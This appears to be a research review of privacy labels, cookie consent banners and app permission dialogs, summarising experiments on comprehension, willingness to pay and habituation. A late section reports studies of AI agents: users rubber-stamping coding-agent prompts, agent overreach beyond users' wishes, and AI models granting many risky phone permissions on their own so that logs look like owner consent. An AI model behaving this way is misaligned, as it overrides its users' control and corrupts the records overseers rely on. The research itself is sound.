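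The remaining British trial gives reason to doubt small effects. It changed only the wording of the button that led to a shop's privacy policy. Saying that the policy took less than five minutes to read doubled the share of people who opened it, from about 16% to 33%. All the new wordings also raised quiz scores, by between 13.7% and 22.0%. But scores differed between the groups even among the 1,401 people who never opened the policy and so could not have learned the answers from it. The team could not explain this and thought it might be due to chance. Effects of 6.8% and 7.7% in the same kind of experiment are therefore weak evidence, particularly the pet-insurance gain, which only just reached statistical significance. The shop result is large enough to remain credible.

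The Behavioural Insights Team (2019) drew on these trials in a guide for companies. The guide recommended using icons to illustrate key terms, but classed the evidence for summary tables, shorter texts and icons placed within the full terms as mixed.

### A null result, and why it differs

Omri Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton, law professors at the University of Chicago, tested simplified privacy notices and warning boxes in an online experiment on Americans, reported in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (2016). They randomly showed each participant a conventional notice, one simplified with techniques that experts recommend, or one with a warning box that drew attention to unwelcome practices. They then asked for intimate information, including about sexual behaviour. Neither simplification nor the warning box made a meaningful difference to what people understood, what they expected to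 happen to their data, or how much they revealed.

The experiments asked people to do different things, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the studies in favour of labels. Kelley's participants and the iPhone users had to consult the policy to complete their task. The British participants earned money for right answers. Ben-Shahar and Chilton's participants came to the notice on their way to something else, as people do in ordinary life, and nobody paid them to study it. Even with money at stake, only 186 of the 1,867 people in the pet-insurance trial opened the full policy.

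Attention cannot be the whole explanation, though, because paid readers also failed to benefit from several of the British redesigns. The quizzes explain part of the difference. When researchers write the questions from the label, a high score means that people can find what the label contains. The American grid experiment worked this way, and in the shop trial the gains were concentrated on the four terms in the summary. When the questions cover the whole policy, readers are also tested on what the label leaves out, which can cancel the gain, as with the phone contract.

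The text that a label replaces matters just as much. Kelley's grid replaced a full policy, and the shop's summary replaced a link that many people probably ignored, whereas the social network's icons were added to 1,900 words of text. Ben-Shahar and Chilton's simplified notice resembles the shortened phone contract and the reworded room-rental terms more than Kelley's grid, because people still had to read through prose. None of the three improved understanding. Ben-Shahar and Chilton's null result is therefore less of an outlier than it seems, and it is stronger evidence against plain-language rewriting than against a table in which people can look things up.

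Its weakness is that people who take paid surveys expect to answer personal questions and may assume that researchers will treat the answers with care, so they would have little reason to read a notice closely or hold anything back, whatever it said. A warning on a real dating app might work differently. The best way to measure the effect of a reward for right answers would be to give the same label and quiz to people with and without one. None of these experiments did this, so we can only estimate how much of a label's benefit remains without the reward. The British shop trial probably shows the upper end of that estimate.

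### The case against mandated disclosure

Ben-Shahar regards such failures as typical, and not only for privacy. His 2011 article with Schneider, *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, and their 2014 book, *More Than You Wanted to Know*, also draw examples from mortgages, medical consent and police warnings to suspects.

The main argument is that disclosure works only if a long series of steps succeeds. Lawmakers have to see what people need to know and write a rule that requires it. Companies have to interpret the rule and produce a usable document. Readers then have their own steps to complete, from noticing the document to using it well. If only five steps could go wrong and each went right 70% of the time, all five would go right 17% of the time. Most disclosures, in their view, do much worse, partly because people dislike making unfamiliar decisions and sensibly spend their time on other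 things.

Simplification is the usual remedy, but Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that it can work, because complicated subjects stay complicated when described briefly. A writer who shortens a disclosure has to leave out facts that matter to some readers or replace an explanation with a technical term that readers do not know. The phone contract's summary table left out such facts, and Apple used the technical term "Tracking".

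They also argue that useless disclosure does harm. Lawmakers can require it with little expense or opposition, so they are tempted to adopt it in place of rules that would protect the public directly. A company that has disclosed can then answer complaints by pointing out that the customer was told. On this account, people usually want advice from someone who has already studied the question, as when they consult reviews before buying a car.

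Ryan Bubb, a law professor at New York University, responded to the book in a 2015 review, *TMI? Why the Optimal Architecture of Disclosure Remains TBD*. He accepts much of its evidence about long, legalistic documents but not its general verdict against disclosure. He argues that the failure of many badly designed disclosures does not show that well-designed ones must fail, and that designers have only recently begun to test drafts on readers and use research into how people decide. Whether a disclosure is worth having must be decided case by case, based on its benefits, its costs and what lawmakers could do instead.

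The experiments give good support to Bubb's point that the failure of one label does not show that labels in general fail. Zhang and colleagues nearly halved the errors people made with Apple's label by rearranging it, without changing its facts or terms. Ben-Shahar and Schneider can reply that even the better design reached only 78% accuracy among people who had agreed to read it, and that those people still did not know what "tracking" meant.

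Labels could also help people who don't read them, a benefit that neither side's quiz scores measure. The Behavioural Insights Team collected estimates of the share of people who open online terms and privacy policies, which ranged from under 1% to about 20%. Journalists, regulators and consumer groups are among the few with a professional reason to look, and a standard format lets them compare thousands of apps. They could then give the public the kind of advice that Ben-Shahar and Schneider think people want. This would work only if companies filled in their labels truthfully.

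Better design does least to answer the objection that disclosures accumulate. Ben-Shahar and Schneider point out that each disclosure competes with all the others. Lawmakers consider them one at a time, and each may be short and reasonable, but a person meets hundreds of them. Practice might ease the burden, since people in the American experiment spent less time on the second grid than on the first. But that study showed each person only two labels, in a session that took about 21 minutes and paid five dollars, and the British trials showed each person two documents. None of these experiments measured how much people take in from a label when they have already seen dozens that month.

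## Experiments on whether labels change what people choose

People can answer every question about a label correctly and still choose as they would have without it. Someone who reads that a map app collects location data may have expected this, and may install the app anyway because it is little use otherwise. Someone else may dislike the data collection but find that every rival app does the same, or that the only exception costs more. The label has informed both decisions without changing them, so an unchanged choice doesn't prove that the label failed. Unchanged choices do weaken the hope that labels will lead companies to improve their practices to win customers.

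Some experiments have people shop at competing stores or pick apps from a simulated app store. Others ask how much more people would pay for a better-protected product. These surveys are cheap to run, but participants don't have to pay the price they name, so they tend to overstate it. Economists call this hypothetical bias.

### Shops and app stores

Tsai, Egelman and colleagues (2011), in *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior*, tested whether people would consider how an online shop handles personal data if they could see this information while shopping. Participants shopped for batteries and for sex toys, which people are more likely to want to buy discreetly. They were often willing to pay more at a shop with a clear, protective privacy policy, according to *Online Consumers Willing to Pay Premium for Net Privacy* (2011), a release from the journal's publisher,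 INFORMS.

The setting suited the label because a pack of batteries is the same whichever shop sells it, so people only had to pay more to get more privacy. Apps are harder to compare because they differ in what they do and in who makes them.

In *Privacy as Part of the App Decision-Making Process* (2013), Kelley, Cranor and Norman Sadeh tested a short "Privacy Facts" display that people saw while they were still choosing an app. At the time, Android phones listed an app's permissions only after the user had chosen to download it. In tests with 20 people in a laboratory and 366 online, the display helped people choose apps that requested fewer permissions. The display was both earlier and clearer than Android's list, so the result doesn't show how much each change contributed. In Balebako's experiments, people remembered a notice better if they saw it after installing the app, but by then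 it is too late to affect which app they install.

Brand limits how often such a display can affect people's choices. In a talk on the study, Kelley (2013) distinguished apps that come with the phone, apps from a brand that people already know or trust, and apps that people pick from the store to fill a need. A label can most influence choices in the last group, because someone who wants their own bank's app, for example, isn't comparing it with others.

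### What buyers would pay for a safer device

Speakers, cameras, smoke detectors and other household products that connect to the internet can expose their owners to hackers and advertisers. In Emami-Naeini, Dixon and colleagues' *Exploring How Privacy and Security Factor into IoT Device Purchase Behavior* (2019), interviewees ranked privacy and security after features and price among the things they would consider when buying such a device. Almost all found a prototype label useful, and they said they would pay about 10% to 30% of a device's price to have privacy and security information before buying.

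To get past such statements, Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues used a price list in *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?* They told participants that a well-known manufacturer was about to release a smart speaker or smoke detector for $60, and that they could earn a discount coupon for it. Each row of the list offered a choice between two coupons. One gave $35 off a device with weaker protection, such as no security updates. The other gave a discount on the same device with stronger protection, falling from $35 in the top row to $10 in the bottom row. Someone who prefers the safer device at $20 off, but switches to the other when the safer one's discount falls to $15, values the protection at between $15 and $20. The researchers said they would pick one row at random and honour the choice, so exaggerating could leave a participant with a worse deal.

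In the first phase, 130 people each judged five improvements one at a time. They would pay about $13 more for a device that stored data online without linking it to their identity than for one that linked it. They would also pay about $12 more for automatic security updates than for none, and about $12 more for a promise not to share data with other companies. Each of these amounts is about a fifth of the device's price.

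Participants would not always pay more for more protection. They recognised that multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password, was safer than a password alone, but they would not pay more for it because it is less convenient. They also thought a device with no online storage was less risky than one that stored anonymous data, but they would pay about $7.50 less for it, mainly because they wanted the storage. Nearly a third preferred manual updates to automatic ones, some because they wanted control and others because they didn't trust companies to change the device remotely. A label that only ranks practices from bad to good would not reflect what these buyers want.

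Misreadings could also lead buyers to choose the less secure device. Before the researchers explained the terms, 60% of participants' definitions of "no access control" were wrong, almost always because participants thought it meant that the manufacturer had no control over the device. Someone who reads the label that way will mistake its worst entry for a good one. People who defined both terms in a pair correctly were willing to pay about $4 more for the safer option than people who got both wrong. Understanding the terms may have caused this difference, but people who already care about security are also more likely to know them.

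In the second phase, 50 people compared three versions of the speaker that differed only in their labels. One label listed the most protective practices, another listed the least protective, and the third gave "not disclosed" for every entry. Participants would pay $38.36 more for the best label than for the worst, $33.63 more for the best than for the "not disclosed" label, and $22.83 less for the worst than for the "not disclosed" label. Fifteen said they would assume a device without information was much like others on the market. A company with poor practices therefore does better by disclosing nothing, and Emami-Naeini and colleagues recommend that governments make such labels mandatory.

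The dollar amounts are less reliable than the order of preferences. If buyers attached one fixed value to each speaker, the gap between the best and worst labels would equal the other two gaps added together, about $56, but participants put it at $38. The first phase has a similar problem, since the values of the five separate improvements that made up the best label add up to about $62, more than the price of the device. The announced speaker also didn't exist, which the researchers revealed afterwards, when they gave everyone $10. Participants presumably believed the offer, but a coupon is worth its face value only to someone who is sure to use it, so giving up $25 of discount may have felt cheaper than giving up $25 in cash. Participants also saw little besides privacy and security information, whereas a shopper sees the brand, the reviews and the special offers too.

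### A trustmark with the details behind a code

A trustmark is a small seal showing that a product meets a standard, and a QR code beside it can link to the details. The US Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary scheme for connected household devices, works this way. Products with the mark have not yet reached shops, but a commissioner at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) hopes they will within a year (DiMolfetta, 2026, *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year*). The FCC is taking comments until 23 December on a proposal that manufacturers renew certification every three years (*FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products*, 2026).

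*Is a Trustmark and QR Code Enough?* (2024) tested labels at three levels of complexity online with 518 people who had bought connected devices. Some also received a short explanation. Participants preferred the two more complex labels and used them correctly, and they were especially interested in the entries on privacy. The explanation helped people understand what the QR code was for, but had only a modest effect on whether they scanned it.

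The preference for more detail is weaker evidence because study participants, unlike many shoppers, have time to read. A trustmark may suit hurried buyers better if they trust it. *Nudging purchase intention towards more secure domestic IoT* (2024) found that showing a higher level of security on a label raised people's stated intention to buy, especially among those who trusted the label or already had a favourable attitude. Participants also placed more trust in the more informative label. The study measured intentions rather than purchases, and its results suggest that labels have the most effect on buyers who are already easiest to persuade.

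### People who would rather not know

Designers can make a QR code easier to scan if people skip it because scanning is a chore, but it is harder to help if people would rather not know what it says. The economist Dan Svirsky tested for this kind of avoidance in *Privacy and Information Avoidance* (2022).

Svirsky recruited people on Mechanical Turk to take a short survey about their health and finances. They could take it anonymously or log in with Facebook, which shared their public profile and email address. In the main comparison, they received a 2-cent bonus for staying anonymous or a 52-cent bonus for logging in. Some participants saw the full terms. Others saw the two bonuses but had to click a button to see the privacy setting attached to each. Clicking was free and immediately revealed the setting, which read "High Privacy" or "Low Privacy". Participants knew there was an even chance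 that the larger bonus required giving up their anonymity.

In the 2019 version of Svirsky's paper, 64% of people gave up 50 cents to stay anonymous when they could see both the bonuses and the privacy settings. When the privacy settings were hidden behind a button, only 40% did, and 58% never clicked it. Clicking was free and might have revealed that the larger bonus was also the private one, so anyone who valued anonymity at more than 50 cents had good reason to click. Many people apparently preferred to take the larger bonus without finding out whether it was private.

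Laziness or confusion could also explain this, so Svirsky ran a control in which the button hid a second sum of money instead of a privacy setting. About 66% clicked to see the money, compared with 42% who clicked to see the privacy setting. Since about a third of people don't click even when there is nothing unpleasant to learn, only the gap of 24 percentage points is evidence that people avoid information about privacy in particular, though that is still a large effect for a two-word disclosure.

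Svirsky happened to run the experiment before, during and after the Cambridge Analytica scandal of March 2018, when the public learned that a political consultancy had collected data from tens of millions of Facebook accounts. In the 2018 draft, hiding the setting reduced the share who stayed anonymous by 26 percentage points three weeks before the news, by 9 points during the scandal, and by 17 points about six weeks later. Among people who could see the terms, the share who chose anonymity hardly changed. The news seems to have made people more willing to look at the setting, but not to value privacy more. However, different people took part in each round.

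*The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026), which reports an online field experiment, offers a rival explanation, attributing seemingly inconsistent privacy choices to people's uncertainty about the risk. Someone who doesn't know what a stranger could do with a Facebook profile may have no firm preference that a label could help them act on. That could help explain why people often give up data for little in return, but it doesn't easily explain why they clicked less for privacy than for money.

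Both explanations have the same practical implication for labels. The words "High Privacy" influenced choices a good deal when people couldn't avoid seeing them and much less when they were one click away. Scanning a QR code on a box takes more effort than pressing Svirsky's button, so details behind a code will probably influence fewer buyers than the same details on the package.

### Hypothetical and real money

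The results below can't be directly subtracted from one another because some studies measure dollars and others measure shares of people. Comparing them still shows how much the results depend on study design. Two of the results come from studies described in other papers. *What is privacy worth*, by Alessandro Acquisti and colleagues, cites a survey by Hann and colleagues that estimated the value of privacy protection on websites from people's preferences between hypothetical options. Svirsky describes an experiment by Acquisti and colleagues in which people could keep the gift card they had received or swap it for another.

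| Design | What people stood to lose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Survey on protection by websites | Nothing | Americans valued it at $30.49 to $44.62 |
| Interviews about connected devices | Nothing | 10% to 30% of the price, or $6 to $18 on a $60 device |
| Price list for a smart speaker | Part of a coupon they believed was real | $38.36 more for the best label than the worst |
| Anonymous $10 gift card or traceable $12 card | $2 | About half kept the anonymous card if they started with it; about 10% chose it if they started with the other |
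| Facebook login for a larger bonus | 50 cents | 64% stayed anonymous if they saw the terms, 40% if they had to click |

Experiments with real money at stake gave mixed results, not the uniformly small amounts that hypothetical bias would predict. The coupon study produced a larger premium than the interviews, though the amounts cover different things. In Svirsky's 2018 draft, 111 people completed a price list with real bonuses. Of these, 42% refused to share their Facebook profile even for $5, roughly an hour's pay on Mechanical Turk, while 31% shared it for 50 cents. People differ so much in how they value privacy that an average premium describes few of them.

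Small changes in the set-up often mattered as much as whether the money was real. In the gift card experiment, everyone was offered the same trade of $2 for anonymity, but the share who accepted it varied about fivefold depending on which card they started with. In another experiment that Svirsky describes, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology received Bitcoin and chose among four digital wallets that differed in privacy and convenience. The order in which the wallets appeared affected the students' choices, and what they said about privacy did not predict which wallet they chose.

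Stated reactions can also look much larger than any change in behaviour. In January 2023, researchers showed 1,505 people entries from Apple's privacy labels. They reported that when an entry said the app collected sensitive information to track people across other apps and websites, participants were 304 times more likely to say they were less willing to install it. A share of people can hardly rise 304-fold, so the figure is presumably a ratio of odds, which grows very quickly as a share approaches 100%. The result shows that people strongly disliked the entry, but not how many would give up an app they wanted. Ben-Shahar and Chilton's warning box did not make people reveal less.

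Sales records avoid many of these problems because buyers spend their own money and don't know they are being studied. Vetrivel, Bouwmeester and colleagues (2024), in *IoT Market Dynamics*, examined sales of connected devices and found that security and privacy information at the point of purchase was associated with higher sales of affordable devices. They could not establish the cause. Manufacturers that advertise security may also make better products or spend more on marketing. The role of price fits the earlier interviews, in which buyers thought about features and cost before security. *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice* lists further reasons why a label has limited influence in a shop, including time pressure and promotions, which most of the experiments removed.

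## Field studies of permission dialogs and consent banners

People usually have to respond to a permission dialog, even if only by closing it, before they can go on. Phones and browsers can record these responses, so researchers have been able to study how people make decisions about their own data, on their own devices, while trying to do something else. Websites can also record responses to consent banners, which ask visitors to accept cookies, small files that let sites and advertisers recognise a visitor later.

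### From a list at installation to a prompt at first use

Before Google released Android 6.0 in 2015, Android phones listed an app's permissions on the last screen before installation. Users could accept them all or cancel. They had to judge whether an app they had never opened might reasonably need every permission, described in terms such as "Read phone state and identity".

In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues studied whether people look at an app's permissions when installing it. They surveyed 308 Android users recruited through in-app advertisements, and watched 25 other people, who didn't know the study was about security, choose and install a coupon app on their own phones. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. Of the 24 observed people whose attention the researchers could classify, four looked (17%),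 ten knew about the permissions list but didn't look, and ten had never noticed it. The observations give some support to the survey answers, although with only 24 people the true figure could be anywhere from 5% to 37%.

Few survey respondents understood the list. Each answered three questions about what a permission allowed, and only eight of 302 got all three right. An answer counted as correct only if it included every right option and no wrong one, and about half of the answers included at least one right option. But the standard terms themselves misled people. Permission to place phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money", and 32% of respondents thought it let the app charge purchases to their credit card, almost as many as the 35% who knew it let the app make calls.

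One in five people in the observed group could describe a time when permissions had made them cancel an installation. Felt and colleagues thought this minority might protect others by writing reviews. In the study, 22 of the 25 participants considered reviews while choosing an app.

Android's designers then changed when apps request permission. *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (2026) traces this change to early findings of this kind. An app now requests access when it first tries to use a protected resource, such as the camera or the user's location. According to *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026), Android and iPhone users can refuse, allow the access once, or allow it from then on. They judge one request at a time, often with a clue to its purpose on the screen. For example, someone who has just pressed "find me" on a map can see why the app needs a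 location.

The clue explains only the access at that moment, but the permission can also cover later access that nobody sees. In *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android*, researchers showed people short scenes from an invented app and asked which resources they expected it to use. People expected access after a related tap far more often than in the background, and seeing the app use a resource after a tap didn't lead them to expect later use in the background. Permissions also come in groups, and *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* describes how, on Android 16, granting one permission can still give an app others in the same group without a new prompt.

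### How often people allow a request, and why

In the largest of the field studies, *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,719 people in ten countries and territories through online advertisements. They paid each person $10 to keep a monitoring app on their phone for 30 days. The app recorded 36,152 permission decisions and asked a few questions after about 30% of them. People refused 16.7% of the time, close to the 16% that Bonné and colleagues found among 157 Americans in 2017.

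The 16.7% includes decisions that people made later in the phone's settings, where 40% of the changes withdrew a permission. Without these later decisions, people refused about 15% of prompts. Refusal rates ranged from 12% for storage to 30% for the microphone, and from 12% in the United States to 33% in Hong Kong. The general public might refuse more often, because everyone in the study had agreed to let a research app monitor their phone for a month.

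| Most common reasons for allowing | Share | Most common reasons for refusing | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| I want a feature that needs it | 37% | I can always allow it later | 27% |
| The app won't work otherwise | 25% | I don't use that feature | 25% |
| I trust the developer | 23% | The app shouldn't need it | 23% |

Most of these reasons concern what the app does, and few people said they had only wanted the prompt to go away. People might be reluctant to admit that, however, and being asked right after a decision may lead them to look for a sensible reason for it. For 24% of the grants they were asked about, participants said they would have preferred to allow access only temporarily, which most phones didn't yet allow.

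People were much more likely to refuse requests they didn't expect. In 2015, Wijesekera and colleagues monitored people's apps for a week, showed them what the apps had accessed and asked whether they had expected it. People said they would be more likely to refuse access they hadn't expected. Cao and colleagues found the same pattern in actual decisions. People refused 12.2% of expected requests and 26.9% of unexpected ones, though they still allowed most of the latter.

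When installing an app, participants were also poor at predicting which permissions it would request. The app never requested most of the permissions they predicted, which may show that people have come to expect apps to ask for too much.

People refused 7.1% of requests when an app had explained why it wanted access, compared with 15.4% when it had not, but the lower rate may arise largely because explanations let reluctant people drop out before Android's official prompt. Many apps put the explanation in a separate window with a button such as "Not now". If the user presses it, the app doesn't open Android's prompt, so the refusal is missing from the 7.1%. Cao and colleagues counted 540 such refusals in English alone. They left them out because the practice affected only 15% of apps, but those are the apps that gave explanations. The 7.1% appears to rest on 1,804 explained requests, which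 would mean about 130 refusals. Adding the 540 would raise the refusal rate after an explanation to about 28%, well above the rate without one. This estimate is crude, since one person may press "Not now" several times before agreeing.

The explanations apps give for permission requests can also be false. Cao and colleagues cite an analysis of about 83,000 Android apps in which fewer than a quarter explained their requests, and a significant share of the explanations gave the wrong purpose. Apple rejects apps that don't provide a reason, so iPhone users always see one in the prompt, but it is written by the company requesting the data. Android lets developers decide whether to give a reason.

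### Cookie banners in people's own browsing

Websites that want the data choose their own consent banners, whereas phone makers design the prompts on phones. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined the banners on 680 popular British websites and found that only 11.8% met the minimum requirements the researchers derived from European law. In its experiment with 40 people, removing the opt-out button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) varied the banner on a live website and found that its position, wording and choices all affected consent. The paper estimated that if sites had to ask separately for each purpose, with nothing selected in advance, fewer than 0.1% of visitors would actively accept third-party cookies, which advertisers use to follow people between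 sites.

Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, extended such tests to the many sites that people visit in a week. Their 563 American participants installed a Chrome extension that replaced each site's banner with its own, or added one where the site had none. For each person and site, the extension picked one of six designs at random and, where possible, passed the person's answer to the site. Participants visited 20 assigned sites and then browsed as usual for a week. The table shows what they did during that week. The last three rows are the neutral banner's results plus the estimated effect of each change.

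| Banner | Accepted all | Rejected all | Closed it without choosing | Accepted some |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, with every option on the first screen | 61% | 14% | 22% | 3% |
| "Accept all" moved to the top | 65% | 14% | 18% | 3% |
| "Reject all" hidden behind a settings button | 66% | 5% | 24% | 5% |
| "Accept all" hidden behind a settings button | 18% | 23% | 52% | 7% |

Hiding an option affected choices far more than moving it or changing its colour. Hiding "reject all" cut rejections by about two thirds, but most people who would have accepted all cookies did so under any banner that let them accept in one click. The 61% who accepted the neutral banner and the 0.1% estimated by Utz and colleagues are hard to reconcile as measures of what people want, but accepting everything in one click is very different from having to tick a series of boxes.

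Closing the banner was the second most common response to the neutral design. American websites normally treat closing as acceptance, but in the survey at the end, 52.2% of respondents thought it meant rejecting cookies and 21.7% thought it meant accepting them.

Participants spent an average of 7.34 seconds on a neutral banner while browsing as usual, and they visited about 53 sites a week. If every site showed a banner, this would take about six and a half minutes a week, which Farronato and colleagues value at roughly $4, based on the average American wage of $36 an hour. To compare policies, they used people's choices to estimate the dollar value each person placed on each outcome. The best site-by-site banner showed every option, and people understood what closing it did. It left the average person about $0.90 a week better off than the usual American design. A single choice in the browser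 that applied to every site was worth another $3.70 a week. Even people who would have varied their answers from site to site gained from it, because the time they saved was worth more to them than the control they lost.

The ranking is more credible than the dollar amounts. A lower value for people's time would shrink all the amounts without changing their order, and Farronato and colleagues estimate that a banner would have to take only 0.64 seconds, about a tenth of the measured time, before asking on each site became as good as asking once. The weak point is the value they put on time, because they attributed people's reluctance to open the settings menu entirely to the four seconds it takes. People may also avoid the menu because they expect a tedious list. If so, the model overstates how much they mind each second. The model also assumes that everyone makes the browser choice and that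 nobody designs it to steer them. Their description of the model reverses the two shares for beliefs about closing a banner. If the calculation did the same, their estimates for banners would be off, but the time saved would not change.

People's stated preferences are consistent with this, since 62.4% preferred a tool that answers all banners for them and 13.4% preferred answering site by site. The Marketing Science Institute version of Lin (2026) adds a follow-up survey in which a separate American sample and a European one gave similar answers about privacy, banner designs and what they would pay. The similarity matters because most Americans see fewer banners than Europeans do, and many European users report being tired of them, according to *SoK* (2023), a review of research on privacy rules.

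### Habituation, from phones to AI agents

Habituation is hard to isolate because people who see more prompts also differ in other ways. Three of the people Felt and colleagues observed said they used to look at permissions but had stopped. At the time, about 90% of apps showed a permission list, so reading it seldom helped anyone choose between apps.

Farronato and colleagues tested the effect of repetition by randomly assigning participants to see a banner at most once every 10 minutes or at most once every 60. The two groups made similar choices, but the difference in exposure was modest. The 10-minute group saw banners on 53% of the sites they visited, and the 60-minute group on 30%. Over each participant's week, the share of banners closed without a choice rose by about two percentage points for every ten additional sites visited. The researchers think participants were probably losing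 interest in the study, though the pattern also resembles habituation.

The clearest decline comes from AI coding agents, programs in which an AI model edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer, often asking permission for each step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers may refuse more often in real work, but that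 doesn't explain why the refusal rate fell during a session.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 developers who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents over seven months. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments per review fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest. Approval of code written by humans fell over the same period, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. However, the agents may have improved, and the study did not measure the code's quality.

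Some prompts leave out information that even an attentive reader would need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files and found that user approval played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but the person who approves it also approves whatever the script contains.

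Making one choice in advance saved people trouble with cookies, but it seems to work less well for AI agents. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Some approved the actions one by one, some let the assistant decide when to ask, and some wrote standing rules beforehand. The standing rules blocked fewer of the actions that went beyond what the user wanted than the other two methods. Most of these actions went ahead because a person had explicitly approved them. Websites ask nearly the same question every time, so one answer can cover them all, but an agent may request something nobody considered when writing the rules.

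### What a log of clicks can show

Researchers can use logs to see what people chose and when, and if they assign the designs at random, they can also measure how a design affects choices. These are large advantages over asking people what they would do. But logs don't record what people thought they were choosing. Two people might close the same banner, one believing that this rejects cookies and the other that it accepts them, and researchers could discover the difference only through the survey at the end of the study.

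A high approval rate is ambiguous for the same reason. Someone who allows everything may have stopped reading, or may install only apps whose requests make sense. Cao and colleagues found that about 29% of the participants who said they cared about privacy refused few requests, and that these people tended to predict apps' requests more accurately than others did, so their approvals may reflect understanding. But repeated approval should not be taken as a lasting preference. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others about agents' permission requests, and they warn that repeated approval may come from fatigue. How closely the practitioners checked an agent also depended on factors such as trust, time pressure and the importance of the task.

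Anthropic's planted command avoids some of this ambiguity because there was a right answer, so the researchers could score a click like a quiz answer. This works only for requests that nearly everyone should refuse. Whether to accept a shop's cookies depends on the person, so a researcher who wants to know if a visitor understood the banner has to ask questions such as what happens when the visitor closes it.

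The click that a website or phone records may come from a program. Farronato and colleagues' extension entered choices on websites to carry out participants' decisions, but AI agents that operate phones can answer permission prompts by themselves. In tests described in *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026), four AI models granted between 21% and 64% of the requests above the lowest level of risk. The phone's record of those grants would look the same as if the owner had read each prompt and agreed.

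## Interviews about app-store privacy labels and audits of their accuracy

People see an app-store privacy label only if they scroll down to it, whereas permission dialogs appear automatically. Apple has required these labels since December 2020, and Google has required its version, the Data Safety section, since July 2022. Developers fill in a form by choosing from fixed lists of data types and purposes, and the store builds the label from their answers.

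| | Apple's label | Google's Data Safety section |
|---|---|---|
| Main headings | Data used to track you; data linked to you; data not linked to you | Data shared; data collected; security practices |
| Kinds of data | 32, in 14 groups | 38, in 14 groups |
| Purposes | Six | Seven |
| Heading with no entries | Missing from the label | Replaced by a statement such as "No data shared with third parties" |
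| Data that developers may leave out | Data they collect only occasionally, openly in the app's interface, and not for tracking or advertising | Data that stays on the phone, that they hold only briefly to answer a request, or that end-to-end encryption keeps them from reading |

Google also lets developers leave some transfers out of "data shared", including transfers to a company that processes the data on the developer's behalf. These exceptions can surprise people. In one of Google's examples, a weather app sends the phone's location to a server to get the forecast and doesn't keep the location, so its developer doesn't have to list location as collected.

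Both companies hold developers responsible for data collected by outside code libraries, ready-made software that developers add to an app to show advertising, count users or report crashes. Many of these libraries send data directly to their makers.

### Whether people notice the labels and understand the terms

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2022) interviewed 24 iPhone users for *How Usable Are iOS App Privacy Labels?*, more than a year after Apple introduced the labels. Most participants had never noticed one. Most already knew which app they wanted when they opened the store, and those still choosing looked at usefulness, reviews and cost. The label appears below the pictures, ratings and notes on the latest version, so someone who has already decided has little reason to scroll down to it.

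The researchers then asked participants to read the labels of two food-ordering apps, DoorDash and Chipotle, and every participant misunderstood or was confused by at least one term. Some took "tracking" to mean following their physical location or recording their habits in the app. One participant who learned that Apple uses the word to mean sharing data with other companies said she was thinking of deleting DoorDash. Apple defines "browsing history" as what people view outside the app, such as websites, and "search history" as what they search for inside it. Most participants' assumptions about these two terms did not match Apple's definitions, and very few opened the page that explains them.

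For *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (2023), Lin, Juneja and colleagues interviewed 12 iPhone users and 12 Android users in August 2022 about the labels of three apps. Five iPhone users remembered seeing such a label before, but only one Android user did, which is unsurprising a month after Google's deadline for developers to provide the labels. Only one iPhone user correctly explained "Data Used to Track You". Google's terms were easier to understand, with nine Android users correctly explaining sharing data with third parties and eight correctly explaining "collected". The other four thought collected data stayed on the phone.

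These scores overstate how well people understood Google's label, because most people's definitions didn't account for the exceptions. Most participants were surprised when they read the list of data that developers may leave out. The layout also caused trouble, because Google's label shows the purpose of each kind of data only after the reader taps it. Only two of the 12 Android users found which data the social network Tumblr used for advertising or marketing.

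Almost everyone Lin and colleagues interviewed said they would look at labels in future, but they said so after talking about labels with a researcher for an hour. With 24 people in each study, the interviews can show that a misreading occurs but not how common it is. There is stronger evidence for the confusion over "tracking", which also appeared among the 200 people who tested the redesigned grid label.

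Google's label did better in a larger study. In *Exploring the Effectiveness of Google Play Store's Privacy Transparency Channels*, Xiang, Pei and Yue (2025) showed 190 American Android users copies of the store pages for one of four dating or news apps. Each person read the Data Safety section, a shortened privacy policy and the technical list of permissions, and after each one selected the kinds of data the app collected. After reading the Data Safety section, 76% of participants got at least 80% of the options right, compared with 35% after the policy and 37% after the permissions. For data shared with other companies, the figures were 55% for the Data Safety section and 14% for the policy.

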